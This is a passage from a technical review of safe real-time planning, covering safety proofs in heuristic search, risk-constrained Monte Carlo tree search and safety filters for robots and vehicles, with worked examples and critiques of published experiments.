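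The craft has to cover 100,000 cells. In each step it can climb, descend or keep its altitude, and the higher it flies, the faster it goes. A craft that stays at altitude 1 never hits anything but needs about 100,000 steps. A perfect planner averages 13 cells per step and needs about 7,700 steps.

Cserna and co-workers measured how hard it is to prove a state safe at each altitude. The last column of the table below combines their figures into a rough estimate of the effort needed to find one safe state:

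effort = (1 − p)/p × expansions per failed proof + expansions per successful proof

where p is the share of safe states. The formula treats the candidates as random draws from one altitude and counts the failures to expect before the first success.

| Altitude | Safe states | Steps in a proof | Expansions, successful proof | Expansions, failed proof | Estimated effort per safe state found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
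| 3 | 95% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 86% | 9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 70% | 14 | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| 13 | 51% | 20 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| 16 | 27% | 27 | 53 | 14 | 91 |
| 19 | 6% | 32 | 68 | 7 | 178 |

The effort grows much faster than the altitude. At altitude 19, d_safe gives 18 steps to safety, but the average proof takes 32 because the craft has to steer around obstacles. Most candidates at that altitude are also doomed, so the planner rejects about 16 for each one it proves safe.

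### Comparing the planners with an oracle

The 2019 experiments also included Safe-LSS-LRTA\*, which is LSS-LRTA\* with a perfect dead-end detector. It never considers a doomed state, so it can use every expansion to reach the goal. No real system could have such a detector, but the gap between this oracle and a real planner shows how much the search for safety slows the planner down. RTFS-0 and SafeRTS both use up to half their expansions on that search. None of the planners hit a dead end in any test, so the results compare only their speed.

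Cserna and colleagues tested the planners in ten random Airspace worlds with altitude limits of 10, 14 and 20, and budgets of about 20 to 100 expansions per action. Both planners approached the oracle's speed as the budget grew, but more slowly in the harder worlds with the higher limit, which fits the estimates in the table. With 100 expansions per round, RTFS-0 has 50 for proofs, which is enough on average to find a safe state at altitude 13 but not at 16.

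In Airspace, the craft flew faster under RTFS-0 than under SafeRTS, and RTFS-0 closed the gap to the oracle sooner, because it attempts its safety proofs only after exploration is finished. The craft never returns to an earlier state in this domain, so a planner that follows the most promising candidate gains speed and cannot loop.

On the racetrack, the order was reversed. Cserna and co-workers used ten starting positions on each of two maps. On the combined track, RTFS-0 drove faster than SafeRTS but reached the goal later at low and medium budgets. RTFS-0 headed for its first-choice frontier state in every experiment, while the states SafeRTS headed for ranked about seventh on average with 20 expansions per action.

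More planning time also made every planner worse on this track. The oracle took up to 50 times as long to reach the goal as with a small budget. Cserna and co-workers suspect that the car revisited the same states repeatedly while the planner slowly corrected misleading h values. A planner that often fails to prove its first choice safe may escape this loop sooner because it goes somewhere else.

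They conclude that the racetrack is unsuitable for comparing safe planners. The oracle's results support this conclusion, because the oracle has no safety problem to solve and so its delays must have another cause. But they introduced Airspace together with RTFS, and Airspace rules out the revisiting that apparently slowed RTFS-0 on the racetrack. The Airspace results show that RTFS finds safety proofs more efficiently, but they do not show that it will reach the goal sooner in every problem. In the traffic world, arrival times fluctuated so much that neither planner showed an advantage.

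### Tuning the search

For the tuning tests, Cserna and colleagues used five Airspace worlds with fewer obstacles. The paper's text and its charts disagree on the obstacle probability, but the charts' figure of 1 per cent fits the stated average speed of 70 for a perfect planner. At altitude 70, a craft that keeps its height then has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.51

of hitting something in one step, close to the 0.49 at altitude 13 in the denser worlds.

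Cutting the exploration share from 50 per cent to 10 per cent made the craft faster. A proof that starts from scratch needs at least one expansion for each level the craft has to descend. With 40 expansions per round, an even split leaves 20 for proofs, too few to prove a safe descent from above altitude 21. A 10 per cent exploration share leaves 36, which raises the limit to altitude 37. In a sparse world, where the fastest routes run high above the ground, the higher limit helps more than a wider search for the goal.

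The smaller share also worsened an existing problem, in which the speed of RTFS-0 collapsed at regular intervals as the budget grew. This happens because many frontier states have the same f, and the planner may run out of expansions partway through such a group and pick a poor state. Weighted A\*, which searches more narrowly and deeply, largely avoided this. A weight of 1.1 on h raised the speed by up to 20 per cent, while larger weights lowered it. Combining this weight with the 10 per cent share doubled the speed of RTFS-0. Cserna and co-workers don't recommend these settings for other problems, and users would have to find the right ones by experiment.

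Remembering dead ends brought no statistically significant improvement in Airspace. Failed proofs there are short, so the planner had little work to avoid repeating.

### What the simulations leave out

In all three worlds, the planner knows exactly what each action will do, and the traffic planner also knows where every obstacle will be at every future step. A safety proof in these tests is therefore always correct, so the experiments can't show how often a proof would fail on a real road. They are good evidence on whether a planner with a correct model but too little time can stay out of dead ends.

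The predicates were also unusually easy to write, at about one line of code each. None of the experiments varied the share of states that the predicate accepted, for example by making bunkers rarer. None included a predicate that wrongly accepted dangerous states.

The budgets are also hard to translate into seconds. A later program by Thomas and colleagues performs about 700,000 expansions per second on an ordinary desktop processor. At that rate, 100 expansions take about a seventh of a millisecond, and a robot with a deadline of 100 milliseconds could make 70,000. The small budgets used in 2019 are realistic only if each expansion takes much longer, as it may when a planner has to check a detailed vehicle model for collisions. Three grid worlds, with three to nine actions per state, are also a small sample of the problems a robot might meet.

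### Later tests and related work

Few follow-ups have been published. SafeTLP, the 2019 driving planner, seems to be the only direct adaptation of SafeRTS. Ruml is an author of all the experimental papers in this section, and there appears to be no independent replication.

Cserna and colleagues tested SafeTLP on a simulated road 100 metres long, divided into half-metre steps. The car could accelerate, hold its speed or brake. The tests covered 104 combinations of four sets of acceleration limits and 26 starting speeds between 0 and 5 metres per second. The published set-up lists no other road users. The comparison method, "plan-to-stop", searches exhaustively for trajectories that end with the car at rest. SafeTLP needed about a thousandth as many expansions, and its plans had a higher average speed.

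Part of the gain in speed comes from the rules of the comparison, because only SafeTLP could plan to brake harder than is comfortable. For a car that starts at rest, accelerates at a and then brakes at b to stop after 100 metres, the highest speed v is given by

v² = 200ab / (a + b)

and the average speed is v/2. If a and b are both 0.8 metres per second squared, the average is about 4.5 metres per second. Raising b to 1.6 lifts it to about 5.2, an improvement of 15 per cent that has nothing to do with the search method. The comparison with an exhaustive search also makes the saving in expansions look larger than it would against a stronger competitor.

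Real-time safe interval path planning, which Thomas and colleagues defined in 2024, addresses a related problem. A robot moves on a grid where obstacles block cells at times the planner knows in advance. A "safe interval" is a period during which a cell is free, so "safe" here does not mean that the robot can get out again.

The planners for this setting store costs as functions of departure time. Suppose that a pedestrian crossing opens at time 10 and takes one unit of time to cross. A robot that is ready at time t reaches the other side at

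- 11, if t is less than 10;
- t + 1, if t is 10 or more.

For a route with several legs, the planner feeds the arrival time of each leg into the function for the next.

Thomas and co-workers give an example of how storing a single number for each state can mislead a planner. A robot at S can reach the goal directly in one unit of time, but only from time 80 onwards. It can also go through X at any time, which takes 11 units in all. A planner that expands one state per round and stores only the best case for each state learns that the goal is one step from S and two steps from X. It then sends the robot back and forth between S and X until the direct route opens, so the robot arrives at about time 81 instead of 11.

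Thomas and colleagues compared three new planners that store functions with one that stores single numbers. The four test maps were a field of scattered obstacles, a level from a computer game, a warehouse with narrow aisles, and a hand-made map with a large cup-shaped trap. Each map had 32 random patterns of moving obstacles, which blocked cells 10 to 50 per cent of the time. They report that the new planners did better under a variety of conditions. On the game map, the new planners had an advantage only between about 5 and 100 expansions per action. Below that range, no planner could search far ahead.

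These planners have no safety predicate and don't search for refuges, so a robot could enter a free cell and find every exit blocked when the cell's safe interval ends. On three of the maps, cells stayed free for 500 to 1,000 time units and a move took one unit, so such traps were probably rare. In 2026, Wild Thomas and Ruml proved that the most thorough of the three planners always reaches the goal. They also found and repaired a flaw in the other two, the same one that can make LRTA\* go back and forth forever. Both results again assume that a goal is reachable from every state, so the problem that SafeRTS was built to solve remains open in this setting.

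Plans that cover every possible departure time can also serve as emergency backups. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* describes how such plans could keep a railway network safe. A delayed train looks up its new departure time in a precomputed plan and immediately gets a safe route. It then sends this route to the other trains, which adjust their own backup plans to fit.

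## Tree search when outcomes are uncertain

In the 2018 and 2019 benchmarks, each action had exactly one outcome, so a single path to a refuge was enough to prove a state safe. In other problems, an action can have several outcomes. For example, a car that brakes on an icy road may slow down or skid. Planners for these problems often build their search trees by sampling possible outcomes, a method called Monte Carlo tree search.

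### Monte Carlo tree search in four steps

The planner needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns one possible next state. Starting from the present state, it repeats four steps, which *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs* (2025) sets out as follows:

1. Select: follow promising actions down the tree to a state that still has room for a new branch.
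2. Expand: add a new state there.
3. Simulate: continue from the new state with a simple default policy, such as random actions, and record the reward.
4. Back up: pass the result back along the path and update the average reward of each action on it.

When time runs out, the planner carries out the action that looks best at the root and starts again from wherever that action leads.

The selection step has to divide effort between actions that have done well and actions that the planner has hardly tried. The usual rule, UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006, picks the action with the highest value of

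average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and c is a constant. Suppose that after 100 visits, one action has an average of 0.7 from 80 trials and another has 0.6 from 20. With c = 0.5, the scores are 0.82 and 0.84, so the planner tries the weaker-looking action next.

UCT ranks actions by average reward, so it can prefer an action that rarely but sometimes ends in disaster. Suppose a fast trip earns 10 but crashes once in a hundred times, earning 0. Its average reward is 9.9, so UCT ranks it above a safe trip that earns 9.

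### Why a yes-or-no label no longer suffices

In the five-state model of the icy road, suppose braking from "fast" causes a skid one time in ten and half of all skids end in a crash. A path leads from "fast" through "slow" to "parked", so a planner that requires only a path to a refuge would accept "fast", while a classical shield rejects it. The risk of a crash is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

To calculate such numbers for every state, the planner replaces the worst outcome in Schmalz and Jain's formula with the average outcome:

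risk(s) = min over actions a of [ sum over outcomes s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′) ]

A crashed state has risk 1. Risks of crashing add up over a trip, as do the gambles that a δ-shield allows. Whether "fast" is acceptable therefore depends on the other risks the car takes, which a label on the state can't record.

The usual way to state the problem is as a constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to a 1999 book by Altman. The planner looks for a policy that solves

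maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total harm ≤ Δ

where Δ is the user's limit. If a crash counts as 1 and ends the run, the expected harm is the probability of a crash. Many versions discount future harm, which weakens the limit. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a crash 45 steps from now counts only a tenth as much as one now.

For example, suppose a car on a dry road can choose between three speeds:

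| Speed | Crash probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 0 | 2 |
| Cruise | 0.1 | 6 |
| Race | 0.2 | 8 |

With a risk limit of 0.05, the best policy is to toss a coin between crawling and cruising, which gives an average reward of 4. No single speed within the limit earns as much. However, the limit holds only on average, because the car takes a risk of 0.1 on half of its trips.

### Putting a price on harm

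A standard approach is to maximise reward minus a finite penalty of λ for each unit of harm. The planner raises λ when the expected harm is above the limit and lowers it when the harm is below. Lee and others built this into tree search in 2018 as CC-POMCP.

Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, criticise the method for relying on a single number, λ. In the example, the car cruises if λ is between 20 and 40, crawls if it is higher and races if it is lower. Until λ settles, the planner spends its simulations on the wrong speeds. They also examine RAMCP, another planner from 2018, which ignores harm during the search and then solves a linear program to find an acceptable policy within the finished tree. By then, the tree may contain little information about the safer options.

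### Pruning with a safety critic

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) moves harm estimation to a training phase before deployment. Its safety critic is a group of neural networks that predict how much harm will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The critic learns from an accurate simulator that is too slow to use during operation, while the planner uses a fast, rough one. To collect examples close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, the training program runs the planner with many penalties for harm.

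In operation, C-MCTS changes only the expansion step. It prunes an action if

harm so far on the path + discounted harm that the critic predicts > limit

The networks' predictions for an action may disagree, typically because the training data contained nothing like it. If the disagreement exceeds a set threshold, the planner ignores the prediction and keeps the action. C-MCTS therefore permits actions whose safety is unknown, whereas SafeRTS commits only to states with a proven way to safety. In one test with a strict threshold of 0.1, the planner ignored most of the critic's predictions, and the average harm exceeded the limit. With a threshold of 0.5, the average harm stayed within the limit.

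The main tests used Rocksample, in which a rover collects valuable rocks and has a noisy sensor to tell good ones from bad. Using the sensor counted as harm, with a discounted total of one reading allowed per run, so the tests measure how well the planner keeps to a budget rather than how well it avoids accidents. Over 100 runs per setting, C-MCTS exceeded the limit less often than CC-POMCP or plain tree search with the best fixed penalty for sensor use. On the 11-by-11 grid it earned a reward of 7.14 with 1,024 simulations per decision, compared with 5.26 for CC-POMCP with about a million. Each C-MCTS simulation takes more computation, though, because it also runs the critic.

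A second test used unsafe squares and a deliberately wrong planning model. Wind pushed the agent towards the unsafe squares with probability 0.3, but the planning simulator had no wind, and the critic's training simulator had wind with probability 0.25. CC-POMCP sometimes took the windy route and entered unsafe squares. C-MCTS always took the other route and never entered them, so a critic can make up for a poor planning model if its training simulator was close enough to reality. When Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the critic on a simulator that overrated the rover's sensor by up to 32.5 per cent, the rover broke the limit more often than when the error was at most 11.7 per cent.

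They also argue that repeated training eventually produces an acceptable critic. A critic that overestimates harm only makes the planner too cautious. If it underestimates harm, the planner tries a harmful action in the simulator, and the bad result corrects the next version. This argument covers only situations that arise in the simulator. On the road, the safety of C-MCTS depends on a learned estimate, which more search doesn't correct.

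Pruning during the search also leaves more simulations for acceptable branches. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) reports the same advantage in searches where a language model proposes the moves. Filtering results afterwards often failed because early violations had already spoiled the search. However, overly strict constraints removed good moves.

### Keeping the whole trade-off curve

Threshold UCT doesn't need a critic or a penalty weight on harm. For each node in the tree, it stores a curve of the best combinations of harm and reward found so far. On the dry road, the curve passes through the points for the three speeds in the table, and the points in between represent choosing at random between speeds.

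In the backup step, the planner averages the curves of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For each state, it merges the curves of the available actions and drops every point that a mixture of other points beats. To choose an action, it finds the points with expected harm just below and just above its current allowance and picks between them at random, with probabilities that make the overall expected harm equal the allowance.

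After each action, the planner must work out how much of the allowance remains. Suppose the car starts with an allowance of 0.1, and the road is equally likely to turn out dry or icy. On the dry road, the car can choose from the three speeds above. On the icy road, its best option has a crash probability of 0.2 and a reward of 2. The table compares three ways to update the allowance.

| Update | Allowance if dry | Allowance if icy | Car's choice if dry | Overall crash probability | Average reward |
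|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.1 on either road | 0.1 | 0.1 | Cruise | 0.15 | 4 |
| Give each road the whole budget | 0.2 | 0.2 | Race | 0.20 | 5 |
| Split according to the curves | 0 | 0.2 | Crawl | 0.10 | 2 |

Keeping the allowance at 0.1 on either road breaks the limit. The car can't meet that allowance on ice, where it takes a risk of 0.2, and it doesn't compensate by taking less risk on the dry road, so the total is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Giving each road the whole budget would stay within the limit only if the car took no risk on the other one. The split in the last row is the only one that does, because it reserves the entire budget for the ice. Both faulty updates earn more reward, so they would score better on a test that measured only reward.

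Kurečka and colleagues state two conditions for a sound update:

- the harm just incurred plus the new allowance must not, on average, exceed the old allowance;
- if the old allowance was achievable, the new one must be achievable too, whatever the outcome.

Keeping 0.1 on either road breaks the second condition, and they prove that CC-POMCP can make this mistake. In their counterexample, its expected harm is 0.75, above the limit of 0.5, even though a policy within the limit exists. In some of their experiments, RAMCP broke the first condition, and its allowance then grew until the limit had no effect. C-MCTS compares every branch with the full limit, so on this road it would also let the car cruise when dry.

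A planner can work out this split because it makes the decisions on both roads itself, whereas the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relies on the decision-maker to declare the split.

### What Threshold UCT guarantees, and how it performed

Kurečka and colleagues prove that, if some policy meets the limit, Threshold UCT comes as close to meeting it as the user likes, given enough simulations per decision. The theorem doesn't specify how many are enough. Its proof requires the planner to try every possible sequence of events many times, so the guarantee is only asymptotic.

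With few simulations, the planner can seriously underestimate danger because it gives every newly added state an extra data point with no harm and no reward. This data point is meant to stop one unlucky simulation from steering the search away from a good branch, but the planner can then overlook a crash just beyond the edge of its search, as LSS-LRTA\* can.

The experiments covered mazes with gold and traps, where the agent sometimes slid sideways, and a model of Manhattan with 250 junctions and realistic traffic delays. In Manhattan, the agent earned 1 for each maintenance job it reached and incurred a harm of 0.1 for arriving late. Each planner ran 300 times on each of about 4,000 configurations. The table gives the share of configurations in which average harm stayed within the limit, at the longest thinking time:

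| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mazes, traps can be fatal | 78% | 59% | 69% |
| Large mazes, traps can be fatal | 76% | 77% | 40% |
| Small mazes, traps only cost | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| Large mazes, traps only cost | 81% | 91% | 52% |
| Manhattan | 75% | 94% | 25% |

CC-POMCP did best in Manhattan by refusing almost every job, but it earned as little as a tenth of what Threshold UCT earned. Some of Threshold UCT's failures are probably due to chance, because a planner that uses exactly its allowance will exceed it slightly in about half of all samples. Under a looser test that tolerated an excess of 0.05, Threshold UCT passed in every Manhattan configuration, but in only 87 per cent of the small mazes with fatal traps. That tolerance is generous, since the smallest limit above zero was 0.15.

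The curves take time to compute. In the large mazes, Threshold UCT managed about 1,000 simulations per decision, compared with about 2,600 for CC-POMCP.

### When the planner doesn't know where it is

A robot with noisy sensors doesn't know its exact state. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it after every action and observation. The search tree therefore consists of beliefs instead of states. A program can represent a belief by, say, 500 possible positions. If 490 of them are clear of obstacles, the robot is safe with probability 0.98.

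*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) requires every belief in the tree to be safe with probability at least δ. When the planner samples a future containing a belief whose probability of being safe is below δ, it deletes the action that led there. It also subtracts that action's results from the averages higher up the tree, so they no longer affect the choice between the remaining actions.

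The subtraction matters because ordinary tree search averages over everything it has tried. In a simulation of a robot vacuum cleaner, a planner that penalised harm stayed as far as possible from a forbidden area, because this made all its exploratory actions look safe, and it never reached the goal. The pruning planner usually ended close to the goal. Neither planner entered the forbidden area in 70 runs. In a harder task, with a cliff and a pit and only 15 simulations per decision, the penalty-based planner had 16 accidents in 70 runs. The pruning planner had none but earned less reward.

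The rule holds whenever the search stops, but only for the tree built so far. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an unsafe belief, ten independent samples will all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To reduce this gap, the planner also checks the belief after the action but before any observation, which averages over all possible observations, including those it hasn't sampled. The effect was large in a task where a robot had to push a puck into a goal without touching the edges, with 20 runs per setting:

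| Required δ | Check before the observation | Runs without collision | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | No | 30% | 90% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1.0 | No | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, every belief in the tree was completely safe, but four out of five runs ended in a collision. With the extra check, the robot had no collisions but never scored.

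Risks can also add up over a run when the requirement applies to each belief separately, as they can with TempestPy's threshold for each action. In a task where the robot had to map an obstacle while avoiding it, Zhitnikov and Indelman set δ to 0.8 and recorded 28 collisions in 70 runs. This collision rate doesn't violate the requirement, which allows a risk of up to 20 per cent at every step.

The planner's choice also depends on how it estimates the probability of safety. In a simulation in *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025), a robot took the lowest-cost path with an estimated probability of safety of at least 0.95 and stopped if no path met that threshold. Different estimation methods led it to choose different paths.

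### Limiting the worst outcomes

A limit on average harm treats a small harm on every trip like a large harm on a few. Suppose one policy causes a harm of 0.1 on every trip, and another causes a harm of 2 on 5 per cent of trips and none on the rest. Both average 0.1. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, instead limit conditional value at risk, the average harm over the worst cases. Over the worst 10 per cent of trips, the first policy averages 0.1 and the second averages 1. The measure is useful only when harm comes in degrees. If a crash counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the average over the worst 10 per cent is just ten times the crash probability, up to a maximum of 1.

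Their planner again uses a price on harm, but it comes with a guarantee for a finite number of simulations. If the estimated tail harm is within the limit, the true value exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability 1 − p, once the planner has visited each node at least

N = 4 ln(2/p) / [ (1 − α)² ε² ]

times, where 1 − α is the share of worst cases. For the worst 10 per cent, with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05, N is about 148,000 visits per node. In the Manhattan tests, the planners managed about 400 simulations for a whole decision. For real-time planning, this guarantee is therefore hardly more practical than one that holds only in the limit.

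Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that adds a safety margin for rarely visited nodes. In a highway simulator, this version cut average harm from 0.573 for plain tree search to 0.148, cut tail harm from 0.695 to 0.236, and doubled the reward. It is less clear whether it met the limit of 4 over 20 steps, or 0.2 per step. Even plain tree search met the limit if the reported figures are totals, but no method did if they are averages per step.

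*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) accounts for rare losses by building risk aversion into the quantity that the planner optimises, rather than by setting a limit. A policy can then score well even if its probability of harm is higher than a user would accept.

### Counting the outcomes that the search has missed

All these planners depend on their simulators, and some programs learn the simulator too. MuZero, which mastered Go, chess and Atari games, searches with a model it learned from experience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that errors in such a model can make the search "confidently wrong", and that MuZero doesn't guarantee that constraints will be met without additions such as a shield.

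Even with a correct simulator, a planner that stops early has seen only some of the possible outcomes. CAR-MCTS, the planner in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026), accounts for the total probability of the outcomes it hasn't explored and for errors in the model's probabilities. This gives it bounds, certain to hold whenever the search stops, on how far the chosen action can fall short of the best one in reward. The bounds don't limit how much harm the action can do.

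The same accounting could in principle bound the probability of harm. Suppose an action's explored outcomes have a total probability of 0.97, and from each of them the planner has found a way to safety that works whatever happens next. Even if every unexplored outcome ended in a crash, the risk would be at most 0.03, which is within an allowance of 0.1. Averages from random simulations can't give such a bound, because they don't prove that any outcome is safe.

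## Safety filters that keep a backup plan ready

A planner can prove an outcome safe by finding a way to safety from it. A safety filter gets the same kind of proof from a manoeuvre that engineers prepared in advance. The filter lets a machine's main controller act only if the machine would still be able to reach a terminal safe set, a set of states where it can stay for ever without breaking a constraint. For a quadcopter, these might be the states in which it hovers well away from any obstacle.

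Much of the demand for filters comes from machine learning. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act without a model of the machine. A filter adds a guarantee from outside, whatever the program has learned. Unlike a classical shield, a filter tests only the present situation.

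### How filters correspond to search

| Search with a safety predicate | Safety filter |
|---|---|
| Explicitly safe states | Terminal safe set |
| Safety proof | Backup trajectory |
| Implicitly safe states | Recoverable set |
| Safety labels from earlier rounds | The last approved plan |

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup policy brings the machine to the terminal safe set within a fixed time, without breaking a constraint on the way.

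The first row holds only if the machine can remain in the states that the predicate accepts. For example, a racetrack predicate that accepts a car crossing the finish line at speed does not define a terminal safe set. Conversely, a terminal safe set need not have a route to the goal, so it may correspond to a predicate that isn't strong.

The larger difference is that a search tries many paths, while a filter usually simulates one fixed backup policy. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 20 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. But if it has to move only 2 metres sideways into an empty lane, and can accelerate sideways at 6 metres per second squared, it clears the obstacle after travelling about 16 metres forward. A search that includes steering can find this manoeuvre, but a filter whose only backup is to brake treats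 the collision as unavoidable.

In return, the filter's test takes little compute. The backup policy picks one action at each step, so looking 100 steps ahead takes 100 simulated steps, while the number of states in a search can multiply with each step. A failed test leaves the state's safety unknown, as does a search that runs out of budget.

### Origins in robot motion planning

In 2004, *Inevitable collision states* defined an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits something, whatever trajectory it follows. LaValle's region of inevitable collision is the set of all such states. Computing this region is hard, and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most approximations are either too cautious or give no proper guarantee.

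The computation is unnecessary when a collision-free trajectory ends in a safe state, because the system can follow the rest of the trajectory to safety from any state on it. Hsu and others gave their planner an escape manoeuvre of this kind for when it failed to find a complete trajectory in time, and tested the planner on air-cushioned robots. The fail-safe trajectories used in autonomous driving use the same idea.

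A backup plan usually ends with the robot stopped, but people may still run into a stationary robot. Roboticists therefore also use a weaker standard, passive motion safety, which requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, described the simplest of the four filters discussed here. At every step, it does the following:

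1. Simulate one step of the main controller.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the terminal safe set without breaking a constraint, carry out the main controller's action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state. If the test succeeds, the next state is recoverable too, because the filter has checked it. If the test fails, the machine takes one step of a backup already known to work, and the remaining steps still lead to safety. The filter may stop a test that takes too long and count it as a failure, since the backup is still available.

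On the braking road, with full braking as the backup, this filter takes the car along the same route that RTFS-0 found by search.

The main controller takes over again as soon as its next action passes the test, so the machine may follow only part of the backup plan. A running robot, for example, might slow down for a few steps and then speed up again.

Bastani builds the backup from two parts. One holds the machine near a resting point, and the other, which may be a learned policy, tries to bring it there. He tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move right while balancing a pole. A neural network trained on runs of 200 steps kept the pole within its limits for that long, but in runs of 1,000 steps, the share of visited states that were safe was close to zero. With the filter, it was 100 per cent. A filter without the second part was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved because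 it could never leave the neighbourhood of a resting point. Strictly, the theorem does not cover the cart, because Bastani verified the balancing controller on an approximation of the cart's equations.

### Following the main controller for as long as possible

The gatekeeper algorithm, which Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, developed for unknown and changing environments, tests longer stretches of the main controller's plan:

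1. Simulate the main controller up to a horizon of, say, ten seconds.
2. Attach the backup to the end of this stretch and check the combined trajectory all the way to the terminal safe set.
3. If the check fails, shorten the stretch and try again.
4. Commit to the first combination that passes. If none does, keep following the trajectory committed to earlier.

The driving planner SafeTLP works back along its fast path in much the same way as gatekeeper, but it searches for the stopping manoeuvre instead of using a prepared one.

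The longer stretch matters when there is a safe place to stop further ahead. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards an 80-metre bridge on which it must not stop. Model predictive shielding halts the car before the bridge, because one more step followed by braking would leave it on the bridge. With gatekeeper, the car can cross, because it can drive for nine seconds and then brake to a halt on the far side. With a five-second horizon, gatekeeper would also stop the car before the bridge.

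Agrawal and Panagou (2025) prove in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* that a valid trajectory is safe for all time, even though the check covers only the period until the trajectory reaches the terminal safe set. The guarantee requires a valid trajectory at the start.

They also give a limit on how much worse the filter can make the trajectory. The combined trajectory follows the main plan exactly until the switch, so penalties for deviating from it arise only afterwards. If every second off the main plan adds a penalty of 1, the horizon is ten seconds and the switch comes after seven, the trajectory is at most 3 worse than the best safe one. The machine can calculate this limit as it goes. If the backup is the best possible one from each switching point, choosing the right moment to switch gives the best safe trajectory overall. In a simulated formation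 flight around several danger zones, the method found nearly optimal trajectories in 1 per cent of the time that a general-purpose optimiser needed.

### Correcting the command with a barrier function

The two filters above either accept the main controller's command or replace it. A control barrier function allows a partial correction. It is a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

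rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero. Finding the closest permitted command is a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, which the filter solves at every update.

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, show why the choice of h matters, using a vehicle that must not pass a certain point. The remaining distance D alone is not enough, because it ignores the vehicle's speed. The function must also subtract the stopping distance:

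h = D − v² / 2b

where v is the speed and b the maximum braking. The permitted acceleration u then follows from the barrier condition:

u ≤ b (γh / v − 1)

For a vehicle at 10 metres per second that can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, with γ = 1 per second, this gives:

| Distance left | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | 5, so no restriction |
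| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 |
| 10 m | 0 | −5, full braking |

Model predictive shielding with an update every 0.1 seconds would let the vehicle hold its speed until about 11 metres before the point and then brake fully. The barrier function intervenes earlier but more gently.

Most machines lack such a simple formula, so a backup control barrier function obtains h by simulating the backup policy. The value of h is the smallest safety margin anywhere along the backup trajectory, including the margin by which the trajectory ends inside the terminal safe set. Chen and colleagues prove that the quadratic program has a solution whenever h is zero or positive, because the backup policy's command always satisfies the condition. The vehicle formula above is the special case in which the backup is full braking. A longer simulation enlarges the recoverable set, and with a good backup policy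 the set can come close to the largest possible one.

The filter in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) changes only the quadrotor's current acceleration, and only when necessary. Like other barrier filters, and unlike an A\* planner, it doesn't make plans of its own. The filter in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) stores regions during operation, somewhat as SafeRTS stores labels, and uses these regions to enlarge the set of states it can certify. It was tested on a simulated quadrotor descending through a narrow slot.

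### Optimising the backup itself

A predictive safety filter has no fixed backup policy outside the terminal safe set. Instead, it calculates a new backup trajectory at every step, which makes it the closest of the four to a search for a safety proof. In the version that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed, the filter looks for a sequence of N commands that meets three conditions:

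- the predicted states and the commands satisfy all constraints;
- the last state lies in the terminal safe set;
- the first command is as close as possible to the one the main controller proposed.

If the proposed command can begin such a sequence, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the filter finds no sequence of N commands, it looks for a shorter one that ends when the last successful plan would have ended. With a perfect model, the unused part of that plan is always a solution. Once the plan runs out, the machine is in the terminal safe set, and a simple controller keeps it there.

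This filter could find the swerve that a braking-only backup misses. But solving its optimisation problem is harder than simulating one policy, and Agrawal and Panagou warn that such problems can take a lot of computation or fail without warning when the constraints have complicated shapes.

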